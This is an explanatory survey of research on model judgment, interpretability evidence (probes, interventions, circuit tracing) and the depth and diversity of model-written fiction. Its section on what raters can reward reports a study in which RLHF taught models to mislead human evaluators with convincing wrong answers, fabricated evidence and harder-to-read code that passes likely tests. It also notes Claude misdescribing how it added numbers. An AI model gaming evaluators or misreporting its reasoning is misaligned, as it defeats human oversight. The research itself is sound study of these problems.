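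Training may explain part of the gap between solving and judging. If developers reward a model for correct final answers, it learns to produce them but gets little reward for noticing a gap in an argument. Petrov and colleagues saw a sign of this in 2025, when models kept putting a final answer in a box although most of the problems required only a proof. A model trained this way might be able to follow a proof closely but not do so when asked only for a grade.

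Some prompts are meant to make a grading model find errors that look right at a glance. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes one with instructions to check each claim from the beginning and stop at the first wrong step. Another has instructions to act as an Olympiad coordinator who gives full marks only to a complete proof.

A stricter prompt can seem to improve a model's judgment without making it better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones. Suppose a model reads 100 valid and 100 flawed proofs. With a neutral prompt, it rejects 40 of the flawed proofs and 5 of the valid ones. With a strict prompt, it rejects 70 of the flawed proofs and 35 of the valid ones. It correctly rejects 30 more flawed proofs but wrongly rejects 30 more valid ones, so its accuracy stays at 67.5%. The strict prompt would have brought out a hidden ability only if the model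 had rejected more flawed proofs without a matching increase in rejected valid ones.

LLMBar avoids this problem because the judge has to choose one of two answers, so being strict can't raise its score. GPT-4's improvement from 73.1% to 82.8% is therefore good evidence that it wasn't using all of its ability with the plain prompt.

FlawedFictions offers similar evidence. While building the test, Ahuja and colleagues showed GPT-4o each flawed story with the altered lines marked, and kept the story only if the model found a contradiction in at least four of five attempts. GPT-4o could therefore recognise every contradiction in the final set with the lines marked. Without the marks, it classified only 64% of the shorter stories correctly. Much of the difficulty seems to come from searching the story and rejecting false leads.

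The Olympiad grades are harder to explain this way, because o3-mini had a correct solution and a marking scheme and still gave far too many points. It may have been unable to follow the arguments, or it may have matched them loosely against the scheme. A tester could find out which by pointing to single steps and asking whether each is valid, with equal numbers of valid and invalid steps so that the model gains nothing by assuming a step is wrong. If the model does well on these questions but misses the same errors when it grades the whole proof, it can follow the reasoning but fails to find the step that needs checking.

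## What the inside of a model shows

A model can reach a right answer by working out the structure of a problem or by using a shortcut, and someone who sees only the answers often can't tell which. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

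A longer test would expose the program, because if two positions differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. But that sequence may be hundreds of moves long, and in ordinary language nobody can list the possible positions. Researchers therefore also examine a model's activations, which may show how it got its answer.

### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations encode each word's part of speech. They run sentences through the model and record the activations at one layer. They label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, then train a probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest.

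A high probe score doesn't prove that the model had worked out the parts of speech. The activations for "walk" differ from those for other words, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) notes that a probe could learn that "walk" goes with "verb". In that case the probe has learned the parts of speech on its own, using the activations only to identify each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The model can't have learned them, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

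selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity (the gap between the two scores) is only 5 points, and the 97% is much weaker evidence than it seems that the model encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were more selective than probes with an extra layer and about as accurate.

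The control task has its own weakness, because it always gives "love" the same label even though the word can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible solution to such a task is pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. Researchers now often design controls around the particular shortcut that worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought will lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama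 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, for example, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a model the prompt "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activations with those from a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component helps to produce the answer.

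### Hidden boards and hidden grammar

The best-known experiment to combine both methods uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on all the moves made so far.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. It hadn't memorised the games, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and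 removed every training game that began with it.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20.4%. Probes with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% when the network was untrained, so the probe alone can't account for the low error rate.

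Researchers later found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect each disc's colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, then the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers. A linear probe can't compute this because it can add but not multiply. Linear probes trained to detect "mine" and "yours" worked. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of the network, so a network apparently needs very few sequential steps to keep track of much of the board.

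For the intervention, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. Later layers partly undid a change made at only one layer, so the researchers repeated it at five. They then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move predicted in place of a legal one counts as two errors, so with the intervention the network made about one wrong choice for every 17 boards.

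They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06 errors. This is stronger evidence than the first result, because the network can't have learned the moves for an impossible board from examples. It must have computed them from something like a record of the squares.

Unlike an Othello board, which is fixed, a sentence can contain phrases within phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied such nesting with artificial grammars. Each grammar starts with one symbol and replaces it with two or three others, then replaces each of those in the same way. Six rounds produce a string of up to 729 digits, each 1, 2 or 3. The digits are very ambiguous. In one grammar, "1 2" can be a complete phrase of one type or the beginning of "1 2 1", a phrase of another type. To tell which, a reader may have to consider how hundreds of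 other digits fit together. Allen-Zhu and Li think a person who already had the rules might need scratch paper and half an hour to check one string.

They trained networks with the same 12-layer design as the smallest GPT-2 on these strings, without showing them the rules or the phrases. Given the first 50 digits of a new string, the networks usually completed it without breaking a rule. They then trained linear probes to identify the phrase that contained each digit, at five levels from the smallest phrases to the largest. These are the results for the hardest grammar.

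| Phrase level | GPT-2 design | GPT-2 design with a newer way of encoding position | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Second | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| Third | 94.3% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| Fourth | 88.4% | 93.3% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Largest | 85.9% | 94.2% | 77.5% | 68.6% |

DeBERTa, a newer variant of BERT, learns by filling in missing tokens using the text on both sides. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the nearest 20 or so tokens are usually enough to predict a missing one, so training does little to make it learn the largest phrases. If they are right, what a network learns depends partly on whether its training task can be solved with a shortcut.

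The usual way to parse such a string is to work out which phrase types each short stretch could be, store the results, and combine neighbouring stretches into longer ones. The networks' attention, which moves information between positions, fits this method. At the end of a phrase, attention is stronger towards the ends of the nearest earlier phrases, even after the researchers correct for distance. But there are a huge number of ways to carry out the method, and attention patterns and probes don't show that the networks use any particular one. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) studies similar grammars, and if its title is right, a network can learn deep structure by starting from shallow regularities.

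### Intermediate steps in Claude

Othello-GPT and the grammar networks each learned one artificial task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single units in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the model with 30 million features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced how active features affect each other on a given prompt, then tested the resulting explanation by intervening on the original model.

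The researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin", which it could have done by recalling a similar sentence. The tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", so it did use an intermediate step. But the tracing also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that was active at the same time.

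Claude can choose a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. The researchers had expected it to choose the word only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they activated a new word at the line break, either "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. Planning a rhyme is a small task, but it requires more than knowing which word tends to come next, because the earlier words have to fit a later one.

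Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the method may have missed some plans. They say their tracing gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The examples therefore show that Claude can do these things, but not how often it does them. Some interventions also needed unnaturally strong changes, such as activating the synonym features at six times their normal strength to make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym.

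In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a more general way to find intermediate steps. Their method, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens, and looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations there would affect the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

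*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the output. In another case, the lens showed that the model had registered a bug in code it was reading. A model could therefore have information about an error before reporting it, or without ever reporting it.

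The researchers suppressed the activations that the lens picks out. According to Anthropic, the model still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but could no longer do more complex reasoning. When these activations are left in place and "France" is active, the model can use it to find a capital, a currency or a continent. Hanson's distinction between babbling and deeper thought may have a rough counterpart inside a single model, since fluent text doesn't seem to need the activations that carry the reasoning.

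The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, apart from some extensions, and gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Another limitation is that Anthropic was studying its own models, though the work has had some outside scrutiny. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that some of the work changed in response to their questions. Their commentary is mainly about consciousness, which is a separate question from whether the model uses intermediate steps.

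### Sums and street maps

The evidence looks quite different in arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and describe Llama 3 8B in most detail. To find the parts of each model that do arithmetic, they used only problems that the model answered correctly. In the layers of Llama 3 8B that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. They matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range.

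A few such rules can together identify the answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. In the real model, each neuron adds a little to the scores of many candidates, and the candidate with the highest total becomes the answer.

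Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered the model's accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules often made up for the loss. More rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a lack of rules. But the rules' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the sums it got wrong.

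Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorising and a proper algorithm. The small network that learned modular addition by grokking did find a single exact method, so networks can learn one. Llama 3 also treats every number up to 1,000 as one token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that people use for column addition. The researchers accept that a model with one token per digit might work differently. The models also had to answer without a chain of thought.

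Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar method. For 36 + 59, some of its features estimate the answer as around 92, while others look up that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys through 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, then looked for a hidden street map that they could draw. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". One network, with 89.3 million parameters, learned from shortest routes. Two larger networks had 1.5 billion parameters each. One learned from shortest routes with some random variation, and the other from random journeys.

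All three networks nearly always chose a legal turn, and linear probes could usually recover the taxi's location. The researchers then tested whether the networks' predictions fitted a single map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both, and the compression score measures how well a network's predictions meet this condition. Distinction recall applies to two different places. It takes the continuations that are possible from one place but not the other on the real map, and measures the share that the network's predictions also allow from only that place.

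| Training journeys | Legal next turn | Probe finds the location | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with variation | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random journeys | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

For both scores, the researchers counted a turn as possible if the network gave it a probability above 1%. A network can therefore lose points because of a small difference between two improbable turns. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises this dependence on a threshold and proposes a test without one.

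The researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on the threshold. When they replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, like detours, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The network trained on random journeys still completed 74% of its journeys when they replaced three quarters of its turns. Yet even that network's routes implied a map with impossible streets, including some that would have to pass over others. To rule out occasional mistakes by a network with a good map, the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

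They also gave eight language models seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 21% on compression, so two sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements often led it to different judgments about what could follow. The 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 53%. All these models are from 2024 or earlier.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) is the study Krishnan cites in which models predicted orbits without finding the law behind them. It uses a different test, called an inductive bias probe, because a law of physics doesn't have a limited number of states as a map or a puzzle does. The researchers train the model a little further on many small artificial datasets that are consistent with a theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, and look at how it extends each one to new cases. A model that had learned the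 theory should tend to extend the data in ways the theory allows.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues argue that a network can perform well and still be badly organised inside. They hypothesise that the usual training methods tend to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores what should be one piece of knowledge in several disconnected parts, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. A network might learn addition separately for prices and dates, then get worse at dates when further training changes how it handles prices. Kumar and colleagues are arguing against the belief that representations improve as networks get larger. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that such flaws are hard to see on ordinary data, because two networks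 can give the same outputs there but respond differently when someone intervenes.

Some findings about Claude count against the strongest version of this hypothesis. The feature that looks up 6 + 9 in simple sums is also active when Claude predicts times in a table of astronomical measurements and publication years in a list of references. Changing this feature altered a predicted year in the expected way. Lindsey and colleagues also found that translations of the same paragraph activate many of the same features in Claude's middle layers, with more overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. In these cases, at least, the larger model uses the same piece of knowledge in many places.

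### Do these findings conflict?

Evidence of planning and evidence of shortcuts don't conflict, because a model can work in more than one way. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, and it adds using a table and an estimate. On a question about the capital of Texas, it used both an intermediate step and a shortcut. Studying only its addition would give a very different impression of the model from studying only its poems.

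The difference between a structure and a collection of rules is also less clear-cut than it sounds. A 2024 analysis cited by Nikankin and colleagues found that Othello-GPT predicts legal moves with many separate rules. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' interventions, because those rules could keep the model's record of the board up to date. For example, one rule might be that if the opponent plays on B4 and already has a disc on D4, the player's disc on C4 becomes the opponent's. The board has a limited number of lines, so a large enough set of such rules covers every case and reproduces the game exactly. Addition has no such limit, so rules that cover all the sums up to 1,000 may be useless for larger numbers, where the ordinary school method still works.

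The training data seem to matter as much as the network. Vafa and colleagues tested two Othello networks of the same design. The one trained on random games did well on compression and distinction and kept playing legally after unexpected moves. The one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves, although the two had performed similarly on the older tests. Random games and random journeys include situations that good players and sensible drivers avoid, where shortcuts are more likely to fail. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding errors to 10% of the training data made their grammar-trained networks much better at continuing a faulty string. But the random datasets were also far larger (20 million games against about 110,000, and 91 million journeys against 2.9 million), so their variety may explain only part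 of the difference.

It is hard to say how far these findings apply to the largest current models. Most of the networks that researchers understand best are small or learned a single artificial task, and the arithmetic models answered in one token. The tracing of Claude examines a production model, but it works on only a minority of prompts, and these are short. Following a plot or a proof would involve thousands of tokens, often with a chain of thought in between. Researchers could start with a shorter text, such as a story in which a character dies in the second paragraph. If changing the activations that record the death made the model write the character as alive in the tenth paragraph, and changed nothing else, the model would have been using that record to keep the plot consistent.

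## Do texts written by models have depth?

A model may keep track of which characters have died and still write a story with little depth. One possible reason is that training on human ratings can reward a property of a text only if raters respond to it. Such training doesn't reinforce properties that raters overlook, even if the model can produce them.

### What raters can reward

A reward model learns from ratings, so the raters' oversights carry over to the language model it helps train. Suppose a rater approves every answer in which they find no error, and finds 90% of obvious errors but only 10% of subtle ones. An answer with one obvious error has a 10% chance of approval, an answer with one subtle error has a 90% chance, and a correct answer always passes. Correcting the obvious error raises the chance of approval by 90 percentage points, while replacing it with a subtle one raises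 it by 80. If hiding errors is easier to learn than correcting them, training will mostly teach the language model to hide them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in ordinary training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs. Then 45 people judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

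| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

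Training hardly changed how often the answers were correct. The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later answers were more convincing but no more correct. With the reward in the first row, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, more often than if they had guessed at random.

The programming reward shows most clearly how this happens. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of each problem's tests (34 on average). This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than that of actual correctness with their verdicts (0.49). The model learned to write programs that passed the sort of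 test an evaluator would think of and were harder to read. When answering questions, it learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a false conclusion.

Most people take about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators had to skim, and they would probably have caught more with more time. But hurried ratings during training can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings behind the first row came from people who had no time limit. Apparently the problem can arise whenever raters make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit.

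Both models had about 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, but reward models tested soon afterwards similarly tended to give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers. Automatic checks now avoid part of the problem in mathematics and programming, but not in fiction.

### Fiction that tries to impress

In *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2025), nostalgebraist criticised stories by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, part of the problem was that R1 was trying hard to write good fiction. It crammed its stories with "eyeball kicks", a term nostalgebraist borrows from the poet Allen Ginsberg for flashy phrases that impress a reader immediately. Astral Codex Ten's examples, which come from R1 and an experimental OpenAI model for fiction, include "emotions dyed and draped over sentences" and a jar that holds somebody's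 laughter.

An eyeball kick is a shallow property, because a reader can recognise it without knowing the rest of the story. A jar of laughter could also be part of something deeper if the story explained early on why anyone would keep laughter in a jar, and then made a character choose whether to open it. But a rater who reads quickly may reward the phrase just as much without any of this, which would explain why training produces so many such phrases. nostalgebraist's essay can't establish that cause, because it is a critic's reading of some stories, and human writers overdo their imagery too.

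Readers also complain that the stories are all alike. A commenter on the blog justismills expects to see the same heroine, Elara, in the same Whispering Woods "over and over". The commenter gave DeepSeek's R1 the prompt that OpenAI's chief executive had used to show off the fiction model, and got nearly the same story. They suspect OpenAI copied DeepSeek's training method. But the prompt asked for a story about AI and grief, so some resemblance was to be expected.

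Ratings are particularly bad at rewarding variety, because someone who compares two stories can't tell that the winner has the same plot as many others. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on Gwern's website, describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of training on preferences. One of its examples is that some models refused to write poems that don't rhyme.

Word counts give a rough measure of this. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, asked three models to write 300 poems each in the style of Walt Whitman, on topics taken from Whitman's own work. Whitman's 300 poems contain about 7,400 different words out of 64,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used only about 3,300 out of 61,000. GPT-4o used about 6,900 out of 68,000, nearly as many as Whitman, so the problem differs a lot between models. A reader couldn't detect the smaller vocabulary from a single poem. A large vocabulary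 also doesn't imply a large stock of plots. Measuring that would mean summarising hundreds of stories and counting how many were really different.

One remedy is to base the reward on edits by expert writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) do this in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* and combine the reward with extra computation while the model writes. A choice between two stories gives at most one bit of information about them, whereas an editor who deletes the third simile in a paragraph shows where the problem was and how to fix it. Rewards learned from such edits should therefore penalize showy prose more than rewards learned from quick choices. They may help less with plots, because an editor can fix a sentence in a minute but might have to rewrite the whole story to fix its ending.

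### Readers and judges disagree about depth

Reasoning before writing might also help, since a model that plans a story can prepare its ending. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested this on short stories. "Psychological depth" here means a story's effect on its readers, measured by authenticity, empathy, engagement, how much emotion it provokes, and narrative complexity. Only the last is close to a deep property of the text itself.

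The researchers took 20 story ideas, most of them from a Reddit forum, and had pairs of models write a story for each. They paired GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, with GPT-5, which does, at two levels of reasoning effort. They also paired R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but lacked R1's training in reasoning. Seven students of English and psychology read all 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story, and chose the better story in each pair on each part of the scale and overall. An LLM judge scored the same stories.

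| Share choosing the reasoning model | Readers, overall | Readers, emotion provoked | Readers, narrative complexity | LLM judge, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) over GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) over GPT-4o | 62.9% | 62.9% | 52.9% | 100% |
| R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 58.6% | 95% |

R1's stories provoked more emotion than V3's, but readers leaned towards V3 overall and found its stories more engaging. This roughly fits the idea that R1's effects were striking but tiring. The lean towards V3 is weak evidence, however, because the 95% interval for R1's share (27.4% to 57.5%) includes 50%, as do the intervals for GPT-5.

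*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? Depends on Who's Judging* (2026), an earlier paper about the same experiment, reached a firmer conclusion. It reported the same votes but gave narrower intervals for GPT-5's overall share, 52.6% to 69.5% and 55.9% to 72.7%, which would mean that readers really did prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4o. The later paper's wider intervals, 43.4% to 77.5% and 45.7% to 80.8%, imply that a different group of readers and stories could easily have produced no preference.

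Two readers agreed on a pair only about 54% of the time, barely more than by chance. For narrative complexity, the figure was 52%. The later paper argues that the readers weren't careless, because most were consistent in which qualities went with their overall choice, and they sometimes agreed unanimously. They seem to have wanted different things from a story. So a vote by seven students, or perhaps by any group of readers, can't settle which of two fairly similar stories is deeper.

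The LLM judge, by contrast, preferred the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs. It combined several versions of three models, and its scores had correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.644) on an older collection of 97 stories, which included much weaker stories.

Such a lopsided result isn't necessarily wrong. If GPT-5's story were slightly better in every pair, a perfect judge would choose it every time, while readers with different tastes might choose it only 60% of the time. This explanation works less well for R1, because readers chose its stories only 42.9% of the time, and random variation in taste should have left that figure above half. The judge may instead have been responding to style. Stories with shorter sentences got much higher scores for engagement (a correlation of −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 write sentences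 of similar length, so something else must also have affected the judge's choices. If a developer used this judge's scores as a reward, training could raise the scores a lot before readers noticed any improvement.

All four models are from 2024 or 2025, and each wrote only one story per idea in each comparison. The stories were meant to be 400–600 words long, which leaves little room for a plot to develop or go wrong. Longer stories would be a better test, but they are harder to evaluate, and an LLM judge may miss many of their plot holes. We know less about whether models can keep a novel consistent than the number of studies on generated stories suggests.

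### What self-training amplifies

Showy phrases might also multiply without raters if models learn from text that models wrote. To investigate this, Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, trained models on their own output and tracked 17 features of grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. He gives each feature a depth from 0 to 3, which is the smallest number of nested grammatical relations a sentence must have in order to contain it.

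| Depth | What the feature needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing from the rest of the sentence | "However, the ship sank." |
| 1 | One grammatical relation | "The ship turned and sailed home." |
| 2 | A clause inside another, or a rearranged clause | "Was the ship that sank insured?" |
| 3 | A connection between clauses, or an unreal mood | "If the ship had been insured, its owner would have replaced it." |

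This is depth within a sentence. Every example in the table would fit equally well into a coherent story or an absurd one, so Liu's results are not direct evidence about plots or arguments.

In Liu's training loop, a published model writes 3,000 texts of 256 tokens each and then trains on them, and the new version writes another 3,000. Liu repeated this ten times without adding any human writing. In GPT-2, words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency and em dashes rose by 29%, while passives fell by 56% and question marks by 92%. These are the average changes for each depth in four of the five models he tested.

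| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

Deep syntax clearly "dies", as the subtitle puts it, only in GPT-2. In Pythia-2.8B, the deeper features hardly changed on average, and the shallow ones became several times as common. Depth 3 contains a single feature, and most of the rise at depth 2 in Pythia-1.4B comes from a large increase in brackets. Shallower features do tend to do better in all five models. Across them, depth has a rank correlation of 0.54 with how fast a feature declines (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.225 for how common the feature was at the start. When Liu trained GPT-2 on new human text instead, the correlation with depth was close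 to zero, so further training alone doesn't cause the effect.

Some of the depths are debatable. Liu puts irregular past tenses such as "sank" at depth 2 and regular ones such as "sailed" at depth 1, because the irregular verbs in his sample tended to occur in embedded clauses. Yet "the ship sank" has the same structure as "the ship sailed". Brackets have depth 2 and em dashes depth 0, although writers use both to insert a remark. Liu found that the overall correlation remains when he moves the irregular verbs to depth 1, or when he leaves out the single feature at depth 3.

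His explanation is that deeper features need more correct choices in a row. If a model makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, it will succeed 90% of the time at depth 1, 81% at depth 2 and 73% at depth 3. The text in each round of training would then contain slightly fewer deep features than the last. But one of his measurements fits this badly. GPT-2 wrote 13.2 passives per 1,000 tokens when it always picked the most probable token, and 5.6 when it chose with some randomness, as in the training loop. If extra steps made passives improbable, always picking the most probable token should have produced fewer of them.

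It is also unclear whether the sentences became simpler. By the end, GPT-2's sentences contained an average of 2.48 subordinate clauses, up from 1.86. Liu considers such averages misleading and describes the later text as long chains of loosely connected statements. His sample output supports him, and longer sentences can contain more subordinate clauses even if those clauses become rarer per word. The texts also drifted towards essays, which contain few questions, and all 32 prompts were the beginnings of statements.

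The GPT-2 result also varies from run to run. In three shorter repetitions with different random choices, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.42 at the same point in the main run. Developers also don't normally train a model for ten rounds on only its own unfiltered text. The experiment is best taken as evidence that some habits people associate with AI writing can grow without anyone rewarding them.

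### Imitating an author

Another way to test a model's writing is to ask for a particular author's style and compare the result with that author's own writing. Alsadhan had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitate Whitman, as well as poems by William Wordsworth and tweets by Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The prompts gave only the author's name and a topic.

The models often came close to the original authors on simple measures. Gemini's imitations of Wordsworth scored 68.3 on a standard scale of reading ease, and the real poems scored 68.1. Yet a BERT classifier distinguished Gemini's poems from the originals with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all authors and models, BERT was 90–97% accurate. A simpler classifier that used only eight measures, such as reading ease and emotional tone, was 84–96% accurate.

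Tone often helped distinguish imitations from real texts. On a scale where higher numbers are more cheerful, Obama's tweets had a median of 20 and GPT-4o's imitations had a median of 97. Alsadhan suspects that training on human ratings makes the models too positive. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprise in bits, also helped. Calculated using GPT-2, it was usually lower for the imitations, meaning they were more predictable than the real texts. Claude's poems matched both poets' perplexity almost exactly, but BERT still classified about 97% of them correctly.

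These models are old, and the comparison doesn't show that their poems lacked depth. A classifier could presumably also tell Whitman from Wordsworth, but that wouldn't mean either poet was shallow. A poem can be good without having Wordsworth's rhythm, and one that imitates his vocabulary perfectly could still be nonsense.

How closely a model imitates someone also depends on the material it is given. Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, asked five openly available models to write like the students who wrote 1,000 essays. A program then judged whether each imitation and its original had the same author.

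| What the model received | Imitations judged to be by the same author |
|---|---|
| Statistics about the author's style | 3–7% |
| One paragraph by the author | 68–95% |
| Two paragraphs | 91–100% |
| The first half of an essay, to continue | 97–100% |

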